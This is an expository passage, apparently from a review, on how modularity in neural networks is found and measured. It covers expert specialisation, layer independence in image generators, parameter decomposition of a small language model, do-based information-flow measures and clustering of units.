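where Eⱼ(x′) is the output of expert j. If three experts score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 on a noisy digit, only the third changes its weights. It then becomes better at removing noise and wins more noisy digits. According to Parascandolo and colleagues, this leads to specialisation because learning to remove noise does not help an expert to undo a shift.

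In 7 of 10 runs, each expert learned to undo exactly one transformation. In the other three, one expert handled two transformations and another handled none. An ordinary digit classifier correctly identified about 40% of the altered digits and nearly 99% after the winning experts had restored them, almost matching its accuracy on the originals. A single network with about twice as many weights as all the experts combined learned to undo only one transformation.

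The experts needed to start out evenly matched in order to specialise, so each was first trained to copy its input. When they started from random weights instead, only one run in ten came close to succeeding, because it was hard for the other experts to catch up with one that won many kinds of digit early on. Having too many experts did less harm than having too few. With 16 experts, six won nothing and could be discarded. With only six, some had to take on several transformations, and the classifier's accuracy did not exceed 72%.

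One of those six took the shifts to the left, down-left and up-left. These shifts are not independent mechanisms by the formula, since changing a number or two turns a program for one into a program for another. With enough experts, the shifts still ended up in separate modules. Specialisation therefore shows that the experts divided the work, but not that the transformations have nothing in common.

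Parascandolo and colleagues trained the experts only on digits, then tested transfer by giving them letters from many alphabets. Each expert applied its usual transformation to the letters. The researchers also altered letters in three ways at once, then restored them by applying the three appropriate experts in turn. Each expert after the first worked on the previous one's output, so the modules exchanged information while each still performed its own transformation.

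The experts had separate weights from the start, so replacing one could not damage another. In an ordinary network, the main difficulty is finding the borders between modules. *Learning Causal Mechanisms through Orthogonal Neural Networks* (2023) also argues that competition alone may be too weak, and proposes a method that enforces diversity among the experts.

### Layers that become tuned to each other

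The layers of an image generator are clearly separated, but each takes the previous layer's output as its input. In their theory of extrapolation, Besserve and colleagues ask whether successive layers are nevertheless independent mechanisms. They write a generator as X = f₂(f₁(Z)), where f₁ is the part before some hidden layer and f₂ is the part after it. In their simplest example, f₁ marks two points and f₂ draws an eye at each. Stretching f₁'s pattern should move the eyes apart without widening them.

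Training may not find this division, because the pictures depend only on the combined effect of f₁ and f₂. If we add an invertible step ω⁻¹ to the end of f₁ and ω to the start of f₂, they cancel and the pictures stay the same. But f₁ may then contain some of the eyes' shape, so that stretching f₁ distorts the eyes. The model is over-parameterized in the sense that many settings of the weights fit the data equally well but respond differently when someone changes one layer.

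The criterion compares the generator with altered versions of itself. Choose a family of changes g, such as stretches, and a property φ of the output that these changes should preserve on average. The generic ratio is

ρ = φ(f₁, f₂) / average over g of φ(g·f₁, f₂).

If the two parts are not tuned to each other, the original combination should be nothing special, and ρ should be close to 1.

For example, suppose the output has four components, and that the first layer multiplies them by b and the second by a. Let φ be the average squared output for inputs of unit size, and let the changes g rearrange the entries of b. The ratio is then

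ρ = ⟨a²b²⟩ / (⟨a²⟩⟨b²⟩),

where ⟨ ⟩ is the average over components. With a = (1, 1, 2, 2) and b = (1, 2, 1, 2), this is 6.25/(2.5 × 2.5) = 1. The data determine only the products, (1, 2, 2, 4). If training instead gives both layers the square roots of these products, (1, 1.41, 1.41, 2), the output is the same but the ratio is 6.25/2.25² = 1.23. Both layers now amplify the same components, and anyone who knows one layer knows the other.

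Besserve and colleagues found that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, drifts towards exactly this solution. A short calculation for one component shows why. The method adjusts a and b to bring ab closer to a noisy target C. With learning rate η, one step changes a to a + sb and b to b + sa, where s = 2η(C − ab). It follows that

a² − b² becomes (1 − s²)(a² − b²).

The noise keeps s from settling at zero, so the difference continues to shrink after ab has reached the right value. If s is typically 0.1, the difference shrinks by about 1% per step, and less than 1% of it is left after 500 steps. Without noise and with very small steps, the difference does not shrink.

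A ratio of 1 does not prove that training has found the right division. If a = (1, 2, 2, 4) and every entry of b is 1, the ratio is 1 even though the second layer performs the whole computation. The ratio can reveal shared tuning only in the property and for the changes that the researcher chose.

Besserve and colleagues tested their ideas on generators of celebrity faces. They stretched all the activation maps of one hidden layer to 1.5 times their width, then ran the later layers on the result to produce an image. In a β-VAE, stretching an intermediate layer moved the eyes apart while mostly preserving their size, as the theory predicts. Stretching a finer layer left slight vertical artefacts. These were worse after 40,000 more training steps, which is consistent with the predicted drift. Alternating ordinary training steps with steps that pushed a convolutional-layer version of the ratio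 towards 1 limited the artefacts.

They tracked the damage by comparing each face with a stretched copy of the original picture. This standard is imperfect because stretching the picture also widens the eyes, which the best result would leave unchanged. The increase in error during training is therefore more informative than the size of the error.

In the β-VAE, the ratios for pairs of filters and activation maps clustered around 1 in the decoder but were much more spread out in the encoder, which runs in the opposite direction. The theory predicts this difference, because undoing a sequence of independent steps generally requires steps that are tuned to each other. A network's layers may therefore be replaceable when it generates data but not when it analyses data.

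### Splitting the weights into pieces

A layer is often too large to be a module, and a single job may involve parts of several layers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes splitting the weights of a trained network without assuming where the borders between modules are. The method treats all the weights as one long vector and looks for component vectors that add up to it. As few components as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be simple, meaning that it involves few directions and few layers.

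Their method uses gradients to estimate each component's effect on the output, keeps a preset number of the most important components, and trains those to reproduce the network's output. The method is computationally demanding because each component is as large as the whole network, and its results depend heavily on how many components are kept. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) removed both problems with a method called SPD.

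SPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of pieces,

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ,

where piece c reads the direction v_c and writes the direction u_c. There may be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. For each input x, a small network predicts the causal importance g_c(x) of each piece, from 0 (the network can do without it) to 1 (the network needs all of it). SPD then multiplies the piece by

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c,

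where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays whole. One with importance 0.2 and r_c = 0.5 is reduced to 0.6 of its strength. The network runs with all the reduced pieces, and training penalises any difference from the original output. It also penalises high importance, since otherwise SPD could call every piece essential.

Randomly reducing the supposedly unneeded pieces reveals errors that removing them all together would miss. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5, so SPD has to count both as important.

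The requirement also rules out a trivial answer in which each input has its own piece that reproduces the right output. That would work if all the other pieces were absent, but not if random amounts of them were present.

### Pieces that are often needed together

These methods decide where to divide the weights by comparing which pieces different inputs need, so correlation in the data can affect the split. Suppose a layer receives D, which is 1 if the picture has ducks and 0 otherwise, and S, which is the same for shadows. It outputs D + S and D − S. We could split its weights into a duck piece that acts on D and a shadow piece that acts on S. We could also make one piece for each output unit, and the pieces would add up to the same weights either way.

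If all four combinations of ducks and shadows are equally common, a picture needs an average of 1 piece under the duck–shadow split and 1.25 under the split by units, so SPD's penalty would be lower for the duck–shadow split. In the often-together pictures, where 40% have both and 40% have neither, the duck–shadow split still needs 1 piece, but the split by units needs only 0.8, because D − S is zero in 80% of them. The penalty is then lower for pieces that mix ducks with shadows, even though the two could be changed separately. Träuble and colleagues found the same kind of mixing in latent factors trained to be independent. It is not clear how often this happens to weights in real networks, where ducks and shadows would also differ in frequency and appear with many other things.

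When several pieces are always needed together for the same inputs, the borders between them are arbitrary. Bushnaq and colleagues treat them as parts of one larger component. They could group the pieces by inspection in their toy models, but grouping them in a language model requires an explicit rule.

For that, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a clustering method in 2026 that looks for the shortest description of which components each input uses. Merging two pieces saves having to name both when they occur together, but adds an irrelevant piece to the description when only one occurs. If two pieces are equally common and there are k components in total, merging them is worthwhile when

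α < [q/(1 − q)] × ½ log₂ k,

where q is the probability that one is needed given that the other is, and α is the cost the researcher assigns to describing a piece. With 10,000 components and α = 20, the rule merges pieces when q exceeds 0.75. It would merge the unconnected duck and shadow pieces, since q is 0.8 in the often-together pictures. It can also miss pieces that cooperate at different positions in a text, because it counts only pieces needed at the same position. The researchers did not tune α carefully, and rarely used the clusters because most single pieces were already interpretable.

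### Toy models with known answers

The simplest test is a network that compresses several features into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs them. It computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each input contains few features, and each feature uses one column of W, so the columns are the pieces a method should find. Methods such as singular value decomposition cannot find them all, because they give at most as many pieces as W has rows, and W has more columns than rows. The table shows how closely the pieces match the columns in direction (cosine similarity) and in length, where 1 is a perfect match.

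| Toy network | Direction, Braun and colleagues | Length, Braun and colleagues | Direction, SPD | Length, SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

In a harder case, a network computes x + ReLU(x) for 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so the inputs have to share neurons. Both methods found 100 components in the weights leading into the neurons, one for each input. Braun and colleagues then removed half of their components at random. The output barely changed if they kept the components that the current input needed, but the error rose sharply if they removed those too. There were exceptions, because some components also helped compute the output for a second input.

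The two methods gave different results for the weights leading out of the neurons. The earlier method split them into about 100 components. SPD found 50 pieces, but the network needed them together, so they counted as a single component. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and that the earlier method went wrong because a preset number was badly chosen. They had not been sure of the answer beforehand, so this part of the test could not settle which method was correct.

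### A whole language model

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied a successor, VPD, to all 24 weight matrices in the layers of their small language model. Random reductions had proved too weak a test at this scale. Suppose there are 100 unneeded pieces, half of which add 0.1 to an output and half of which subtract 0.1. Random reductions typically shift the output by about 0.3, but removing only the negative pieces shifts it by 5. VPD therefore adds an adversary that searches for the most damaging reductions of supposedly unneeded pieces.

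An unlimited adversary would be too strict a test, because it could exploit harmless noise in this way on any single text. When the researchers evaluate a split, they make the adversary use the same reductions for every text in a batch, so it has to find systematic faults.

VPD found about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each position in a text. When the researchers gave VPD between half and four times as many pieces to work with, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a stricter count, so VPD was not just dividing the weights more finely. The next table gives the model's error in predicting text under different reductions. The last column shows the point in its original training when the model had the same error.

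| Pieces in use | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The pieces reproduce much of the model's behaviour, but the lost performance took most of the training to acquire. A more serious weakness appeared in the adversary's search, where the divergence between the reduced model's predictions and the original's rose from 0.83 after 20 steps to 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Most combinations of the pieces that VPD classifies as unneeded can therefore be removed, but removing some combinations wrecks the output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this matters only if someone is likely to make such a combination of changes, though they think a better split is possible.

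The split is also not unique. Between runs with different random seeds, the best-matching pieces had an average cosine similarity of only 0.28, though this was well above the 0.01 for untrained pieces. The researchers suggest there may be many equally good ways to divide the same weights.

Some individual pieces had specific effects. In a prompt with an open angle bracket, the model gave a closing one a probability of 0.547. Removing one piece reduced this to 0.158, removing another reduced it to 0.243, and removing both reduced it to 0.046. Much of the probability moved to other closing symbols, so the two pieces seem to help choose the kind of bracket, while other parts of the model detect that something needs closing. The two pieces have separate effects, but they aren't isolated from each other, because one also feeds the pieces that drive the other.

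A search for all the pieces behind this prediction found that 14 were enough when every other piece was removed, but the same 14 failed completely when an adversary controlled the others. For an earlier position in the same prompt, a search that had to withstand the adversary kept 162 pieces.

Removing a piece shows whether the model needs it, but the principle of independent mechanisms also requires that the piece be replaceable. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with a piece that is active at the start of emoticons such as :) and almost nowhere else. They kept the direction it reads and replaced the direction it writes with one that favours the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces.

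The edit worked, with some side effects on other predictions. The researchers compared it with small trained corrections to the same weight matrix. A correction trained on 10 examples had smaller side effects than the manual edit close to the emoticons but larger ones elsewhere, while one trained on 947 examples did better in both places. The researchers had picked emoticons because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to them, so most edits would probably be harder.

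## Measuring how much information one module sends to another

In the small language model, one of the two pieces that predict closing brackets also feeds the pieces that drive the other, so editing the first would affect both. Someone planning such an edit needs to know how much information passes between modules, ideally in bits. Let A be the network's input, B a module that may be sending information, and C a module that may be receiving it. The measure should be zero if B and C merely both respond to A, and positive if C uses B's output.

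### Why simpler measures fail

The simplest measures, counting the connections from B to C or adding up the sizes of their weights, can mislead because a large weight may carry no information. Suppose C is a unit that replaces negative totals with zero, its constant term is −100, and its only input comes from B through a weight of 10. If B's output never exceeds 5, C is always zero. Scores from graph theory have the same problem, since they are high when most of the connection strength lies within groups rather than between them. Counting the numbers that pass along a connection can also mislead, because C may respond only to whether B's output is positive. C then receives 1 bit per picture if the output is positive for half the pictures, and 0.47 bits if it is positive for 90% of them, however many digits the output has.

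Mutual information is measured in bits, but it includes information that both modules get from the input. This is why the duck and shadow tracks share 0.28 bits even though they are not connected. Mutual information is also the same in both directions, so it can't be used to tell which module is sending.

We could try to remove the shared part by conditioning on the input. The conditional mutual information I(B;C|A) is the number of bits B and C share once A is known. It is correctly zero for the unconnected tracks, but it is also zero for every other pair of modules in an ordinary network. The picture determines all the activations, so once we know the picture, B's output adds no information about C, even if the shadow module gets its duck count from the duck module. By the same reasoning, someone who is told the answer to a long multiplication receives no information, because the question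 already determined the answer.

*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (Ay, 2020) gives an example in which the measure fails gradually. A is 0 or 1 with equal probability, B usually equals A, and C copies B. Since C gets everything from B, B sends it 1 bit regardless of how often A and B agree. But I(B;C|A) is 0.47 bits if they agree 90% of the time, 0.08 bits if they agree 99% of the time, and zero if they always agree.

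Transfer entropy, a common measure for time series, has the same weakness, because it conditions on the receiver's own past. Janzing and colleagues describe two series that copy each other at every step. The past of each series is enough to predict its next value, so the transfer entropy is zero, even though each series gets all its values from the other.

### Replacing a module's output

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, compare measuring information flow to tracing water in a river by adding dye and seeing where it turns up. The equivalent of the dye is a signal unrelated to anything else in the system. They warn that the comparison is imperfect because information flows, unlike flows of water, are not additive.

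To apply the idea to a network, a researcher first records how often B takes each value, P(b). The researcher then runs the network again, replacing B's output on each picture with a value drawn from P(b) without regard to the picture. B's values are as common as before, but they no longer depend on the input, so C can depend on them only if B influences C. Ay and Polani's measure is

I(B → C) = Σ P(b) P(c|do(b)) log₂ [ P(c|do(b)) / P\*(c) ],

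where the sum runs over all values of b and c, and P\*(c) = Σ P(b′) P(c|do(b′)) is how often C takes the value c over all the replacement runs. This is the ordinary mutual information between the replacement value and C's response. It is zero for the unconnected tracks, since forcing the duck track's value does not affect the shadow track.

Ay and Polani also show why we cannot tell from recorded activity how much information one module sends to another. In two of their circuits, X and Y both copy the same random bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In the first circuit, Z always copies X. In the second, Z copies X only if X and Y agree, and is random otherwise. Since X and Y always agree, the two circuits produce identical records. But if we hold Y fixed and set X to 0 or 1 with equal probability, X sends Z 1 bit in the first circuit and only 0.31 bits in the second.

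### Three small circuits

Three circuits show where the measure works and where it needs to be modified. The calculations are illustrations, not published results, although Ay and Polani use similar circuits. In each circuit, A is a fair bit and B copies it.

In the common-input circuit, B and C both copy A, so they are always equal and share 1 bit of information. If we replace B's output, C still copies A and equals 1 with probability 1/2 whatever B is, so B sends no information to C.

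In the relay circuit, C copies B. The two again share 1 bit, but now C always takes B's replacement value. P(c|do(b)) is 1 when c = b, and P\*(c) is 0.5, so B sends log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit.

In the exclusive-or circuit, C is 1 if A and B differ. A and B are always equal unless we intervene, so C is always 0 and shares no information with B. If we set B to either value, C is 1 for half the inputs, so the measure is zero. As with the odd and even counts, the influence appears only when we fix the input. C then equals B if A is 0 and is the opposite of B if A is 1.

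The repair is to calculate the flow separately for each input and then take the average:

Σ P(a) P(b) P(c|a, do(b)) log₂ [ P(c|a, do(b)) / Σ P(b′) P(c|a, do(b′)) ].

| Circuit | Shared, I(B;C) | Shared once A is known, I(B;C\|A) | Sent, averaging over A first | Sent, with A fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common input, C = A | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relay, C = B | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Exclusive-or, C = A xor B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

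The repaired version draws B's replacement from P(b) even when A is fixed. Ay and Polani also have a version that holds other variables fixed, but B still responds to them. Janzing and colleagues object that if we set A and B copies it, B has only one possible value and appears to send nothing. Ay and Polani's version therefore gives zero for both the exclusive-or circuit and the relay.

Janzing and colleagues instead imagine cutting the connection from B to C and feeding C values drawn at random from P(b). Their measure compares C's behaviour with and without the cut. In a network without randomness, it is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability that replacing B's value with such a random draw would leave C unchanged. This measure also gives 0, 1 and 1 bit for the three circuits.

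The two repairs can disagree. Suppose A is 1 in only 10% of pictures, B copies it, and C is 1 only if both are 1. B affects C only in the pictures where A is 1. There, C takes B's replacement value, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the average over all pictures is 0.05 bits. The wire-cutting measure gives 0.1 × log₂ 10 = 0.33 bits, because a random replacement would preserve C's actual value in only a tenth of the pictures where A is 1. The lower figure measures how much C varies with the replacements, while the higher one measures how badly cutting the wire would disrupt C's normal behaviour, which is probably more relevant to someone thinking of removing B.

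The choice of denominator also matters. It is tempting to use C's ordinary frequencies, P(c), instead of P\*(c), because they are already on record. This adds an extra term to Ay and Polani's measure,

Σ P\*(c) log₂ [ P\*(c) / P(c) ],

which shows how much the replacements change C's overall frequencies, not how much C depends on the value of B. The term is zero for the common-input and relay circuits. In the exclusive-or circuit, C is 1 in half the replacement runs but never in ordinary ones, so the sum includes 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0), which is infinite. In a real network, the same would happen whenever a replacement gave C a value missing from the ordinary record.

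Ay proposes a different measure, in which the contributions of A and B add up to the information they jointly share with C. It treats values of A as the same if they have the same effect on C for every value of B. In the relay circuit, C doesn't depend on A, so the measure attributes the whole bit to B. But in the exclusive-or circuit C never varies, so A and B share no information with C and both contributions are zero. No measure that divides up the observed information can detect B's influence there.

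### Following one message through a network

Interventions are easy in a neural network but not in a brain, so neuroscientists often have to rely on recordings. With this use in mind, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2019), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, developed a way to track information about a chosen variable M, called the message. M might be whether the picture contains ducks. In the version for neural networks, a unit V carries M-information flow if

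I(M; V | V′) > 0

for some set V′ of other units in the same layer, which may be empty. The amount of flow is the largest value that any choice of V′ gives.

The definition uses conditioning because information can be split between units, as in the odd-or-even example. If Z is a fair random bit, independent of M, one unit can hold M xor Z and another Z, so only the two together reveal M. Without conditioning, M would seem to disappear in this layer and reappear in the next. Venkatesh and colleagues proved that, under their definition, an unbroken path of information flow always connects the input to any output that depends on M.

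A drawback is that the unit holding Z counts as carrying M, even though nothing about M went into it. In *How else can we define Information Flow in Neural Circuits?*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover therefore consider a counterfactual definition, in which a unit carries M if changing M alone, with every other source of randomness fixed, could change the unit's value. This excludes the unit holding Z and still guarantees an unbroken path. They prove that no definition based only on recorded activity can both guarantee such paths and always agree with the counterfactual one. A flaw of the counterfactual definition is that it counts a unit holding M xor Z as carrying M even if the network has discarded Z, so that no later layer can recover M.

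M-information flow takes little compute and can help guess where to intervene, but it does not measure exchange between modules. By this definition, the shadow track carries at least 0.28 bits about ducks, although it has no connection to the duck track.

### Whether flows predict the effect of an edit

Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021) tested such guesses in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, using small networks trained on biased data. On one dataset, taken from the US census, the networks predicted whether a person's income was high. The researchers had selected the records so that two thirds of the men but only one third of the women had high incomes. They measured the flow of information about income, which accurate predictions require, and about sex, which makes the predictions biased. They then removed connections one at a time and recorded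 the changes in accuracy and bias.

They estimated the flows by training classifiers to guess the message from the activations. If a message is equally likely to be yes or no and a classifier guesses it with accuracy a, the activations contain at least 1 − H(a) bits about it, where H(a) is the entropy of a variable that is yes with probability a and no otherwise. An accuracy of 80% implies at least 0.28 bits, and 90% implies at least 0.53. They scored each connection by multiplying the flow at the unit it leaves by the size of the connection's weight.

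The next table gives the correlation, across 100 networks of each kind, between a connection's score and the change when the researchers removed that connection. A negative number means that removing connections with more flow caused larger drops. "Label" is what the network should predict, and "attribute" is the source of bias.

| Network | Connections | Label flow and accuracy | Attribute flow and bias |
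|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, 3 hidden units | first layer | −0.35 | −0.47 |
| Artificial data, 3 hidden units | last layer | −0.20 | −0.03 |
| Census, 3 hidden units | first layer | −0.77 | −0.52 |
| Census, 3 hidden units | last layer | −0.11 | −0.18 |
| Census, 6 hidden units | first layer | −0.57 | −0.62 |
| Census, 6 hidden units | middle layer | −0.51 | −0.48 |
| Census, 6 hidden units | last layer | −0.04 | −0.10 |
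| Handwritten digits, 30 hidden units | five layers | −0.19 to 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.12 |

Flows predicted the effects fairly well in the early layers of the smallest networks, but hardly at all in the digit network. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that no single connection matters much in a larger network. They attribute the weak results for the last layer to its two output units, which encode the same yes-or-no answer, so cutting a connection to one leaves the other intact. The score also includes the connection's weight, and cutting a large weight would tend to have more effect whatever information it carried.

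Targeting several parts at once worked better. When the researchers gradually weakened the parts with the most attribute flow relative to label flow, bias in the networks trained on artificial data fell by almost 10 percentage points, while accuracy fell by about 2 points. In a comparison on the census data, this strategy also gave a better trade-off between bias and accuracy than weakening parts at random.

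Venkatesh and colleagues give two reasons why such predictions can fail. A unit may carry plenty of information about the message but have outgoing weights of zero, so removing it changes nothing. Another unit may carry no information about the message but act as a gate that controls whether a later unit passes the message on. Flows can therefore help a researcher choose which interventions to try, but the researcher still has to run them to find out their effects.

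### Obstacles to measuring exchange in real networks

No published study seems to have used the do-based measure to judge the modules of a trained network. The measure works in circuits with a few bits, but applying it to larger networks raises several difficulties.

One problem is that the measure is hard to estimate, because activations are continuous and a module may contain many units. If we sort the activations of 20 units into ten bins each, there are 10²⁰ possible combinations. In 1,000 runs, B will probably never repeat a combination, and neither will C. A simple count of frequencies will then give log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, even if C ignores B. The measure also doesn't reflect the size of an effect. If C changes by a millionth of its usual range whenever B changes, we can still work out B's value from an exact record of C.

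A researcher can limit the second problem by adding a little noise to C, so that tiny changes add almost nothing to the measurement. If C's response to B has a Gaussian distribution three times as wide as the noise, B sends ½ log₂(1 + 3²) = 1.66 bits, but if the response is only a tenth as wide as the noise, B sends 0.007 bits. Because the result depends on the noise level, it is useful mainly for comparing modules measured with the same amount of noise.

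When there are many units, a classifier avoids counting combinations. It could predict from C's response which of two replacement values B had received, and its accuracy would give a lower bound on the flow. A poor classifier would underestimate the flow. Venkatesh and colleagues also tried a Gaussian formula, which took under two minutes, compared with more than 11 hours for the full analysis with a nonlinear classifier. Its results were similar to the classifier's on the census data but erratic on the artificial data, where the relationships were nonlinear.

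Choosing the replacement values is also difficult. Random replacements create combinations of B and the input that never occur in ordinary runs, so C's response may be an artefact, as with activation swaps. We could take replacements only from similar pictures, but this can hide the influence we are looking for. In the relay and exclusive-or circuits, only one value of B occurs with each input, so no allowed replacement would change anything. Janzing and colleagues defend using P(b) because it is the only distribution that someone with access to the wire alone could observe.

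Even then, the measure is small for rare signals. If B is 1 in only one picture out of 100 and 0 in the rest, and C copies it, B sends only 0.08 bits. An alternative is channel capacity, the largest flow that any distribution of replacements could produce, which is 1 bit here. Janzing and colleagues describe capacity as potential influence but prefer the usual distribution, partly because the effects of rare values are hard to estimate from little data. But an edit might make a rare value common, and capacity would then be the better guide.

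The result also depends on what else the researcher holds fixed, because B may influence C directly or through other modules. According to *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008), measuring the direct flow requires holding enough other variables fixed to block every indirect route. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) adds that Ay and Polani's framework can measure the total effect, and the direct effect when other variables are held fixed, but has no counterpart to the standard measure of indirect effects.

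We also can't infer an indirect effect from the individual links in a causal chain. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. He ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, but he would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, B may affect C and C may affect the output, even though changing B doesn't change the output.

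The last difficulty arises when a researcher has no candidate modules and must search for the division with the least exchange. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide n units into two groups, which is 524,287 for 20 units and about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100, and each division needs its own interventions. A search could use a score that takes less compute to select promising divisions, then apply the full measure only to those. It would also need to account for group size, since splitting off a single inactive unit gives zero exchange but does not identify a useful module. A researcher who already has ten candidate modules has only 90 directed pairs to test.

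### Redundant modules

Testing pairs can still miss modules that do the same job. Mueller uses a standard example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so a test that removes one throw at a time would find that neither mattered.

For a network version, suppose B₁, B₂ and B₃ all copy A, a fair random bit, and C is 1 if at least two of them are 1. Changing only one of them never changes C, so each sends zero bits by every do-based measure above, even though C depends only on these three. If we replace B₁ and B₂ together with the values they had on another input, C takes their new value, so the pair sends 1 bit.

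Sometimes a different intervention on a single component is enough to reveal its effect. If C is 1 when either of two copies is 1, switching one copy off never changes C, because whenever that copy was on, the other is on too. But when both are off, switching one on changes C. Mueller therefore recommends activating components where they are normally inactive as well as removing them where they are active. The do-based measure includes both kinds of change, and gives 0.5 bits for each copy with the input fixed.

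Mueller also discusses backup components, which act only when the main component fails. Researchers have found these in language models. Removing the main component and then testing the others can reveal them. Redundant causes that act at the same time are harder to find, because there is no obvious one to remove first. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of redundancy in a large language model. Components with similar effects usually each add something measurable, so intervening on one at a time can still detect them.

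The general remedy is to intervene on several components together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A thousand components form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. As a compromise, Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds up a set one component at a time. This search can fail at the first step if no component has any effect alone, as in the circuit with three copies.

Joint interventions also require deciding whether the replacement values should match. In the circuit with three copies, replacing B₁ and B₂ with a matching pair gives a flow of 1 bit, while drawing their values independently gives 0.81 bits. The choice matters more if C is the exclusive-or of two copies, because matching replacements leave C at 0, while independent ones change it to 1 half the time. Janzing and colleagues draw the values independently for this reason.

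Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, tested joint interventions in an artificial network whose redundant and cooperating components were known in advance. The system learned from the results of some interventions to predict the results of others. Across 30 runs, raising the number of pairs it could test from 4 to 56 reduced the average prediction error from 0.034 to 0.015. It identified redundant components well but did not reliably identify cooperating ones.

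## Whether different criteria find the same modules

Researchers have mostly applied these tests to different networks, so it is unclear whether two tests would find the same modules in one network. A few experiments address this by comparing them on the same networks, or by imposing one kind of separation during training and checking whether another also appears.

### Grouping units by their inputs or by their effects

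Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, treated a module as a cluster of units that do similar things, and compared four meanings of "similar". Two are based on how the input affects the units, and the other two on how the units affect the output or the loss. In the table, h is a unit's activation, x a pixel, y an output, L the loss (the error that training reduces) and ⟨ ⟩ an average over pictures. The similarity of units i and j is the absolute value of the average shown.

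| Measure | Based on | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | inputs | ⟨(hᵢ − mean of hᵢ)(hⱼ − mean of hⱼ)⟩ |
| Input sensitivity | inputs | ⟨Σₖ (∂hᵢ/∂xₖ)(∂hⱼ/∂xₖ)⟩ |
| Output sensitivity | outputs | ⟨Σₖ (∂yₖ/∂hᵢ)(∂yₖ/∂hⱼ)⟩ |
| Loss Hessian | outputs | ⟨∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ⟩ |

The covariance measure represents the independence account. Independent units have zero covariance, so if a layer consists of independent modules, all the similarity it measures lies within modules. But zero covariance does not imply independence. For example, the units that hold d + s and d − s can have zero covariance and still share information.

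The loss Hessian is closer to the causal account. It measures how much the effect of changing one unit depends on the value of another. Lange and colleagues took this idea from the engineer Hod Lipson, who proposed that the more a part's effect depends on elements outside it, the less localised its function is.

The two accounts can disagree completely. Suppose a layer has four units, which count the ducks on the left of the picture, the ducks on the right, the shadows on the left and the shadows on the right. The network must output the total number of ducks and the total number of shadows. On each side, the duck and shadow counts have a correlation of 0.6, but the two sides are unrelated. Grouping by covariance then pairs the duck unit and the shadow unit on each side. Grouping by input sensitivity gives the same pairs if the units on each side respond to the same pixels.

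The measures based on outputs group the two duck units together and the two shadow units together. If the loss is the sum of the squared errors in the two totals, raising the left duck unit by 1 adds 1 to the loss when the duck total was correct. When the right duck unit is already 1 too high, the same change raises the loss from 1 to 4, which adds 3. The difference of 2 is the Hessian's entry for the two duck units. The entry for the left duck and left shadow units is zero, because an error in one total doesn't change how much an error in the other adds to the loss.

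To turn similarities into modules, Lange and colleagues searched for the clusters with the highest score

Q = Σ [ share of similarity within the cluster − (share attached to the cluster's units)² ],

where the sum runs over clusters and ignores each unit's similarity to itself. The squared term is the share one would expect within the cluster if similarity were spread at random. In the example, the covariance pairs each contain half of the similarity and have half attached to them, so Q = 2 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.5. With all four units in one cluster, Q is 0. If we keep the covariance similarities but use the pairs from the Hessian, no similarity lies within a cluster and Q is −0.5. Each account gives a high score to its own modules and a negative one to the other's.

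Lange and colleagues trained more than 300 fully connected networks to recognise handwritten digits. The basic version had two hidden layers of 64 units, and they also tried wider and deeper ones. They varied three common forms of regularisation: two penalties on large weights, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. They used each measure with and without rescaling, then compared the resulting clusters within each layer of each network.

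The two measures based on inputs usually produced similar clusters, as did the two based on outputs, but the input-based clusters agreed little with the output-based ones. This held in the wider and deeper networks too. One possible explanation was that Q has many nearly equal maxima, so two clusterings could look different and still score well on both measures. The researchers tested this by scoring each measure's clusters with the other's similarities, as in the example, and found broadly the same division between input-based and output-based measures.

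Much of the agreement between the output-based measures was already present in untrained networks, so it is weak evidence of what the networks learned. The input-based measures agreed only after training. Training also slightly increased the agreement between the output-based and input-based measures.

Dropout raised Q more than the weight penalties did in the basic and deeper networks, although Lange and colleagues had predicted that it would lower Q by spreading each function over many units. Units within a cluster became near-copies of each other, perhaps because a copy can stand in for a unit that dropout removes, while the number of clusters hardly changed. A high Q can therefore come from duplicated units. If a layer has two unrelated units and we add a copy of each, Q is 0.5, but the layer computes nothing new. Interventions on one unit at a time can also miss such redundant copies.

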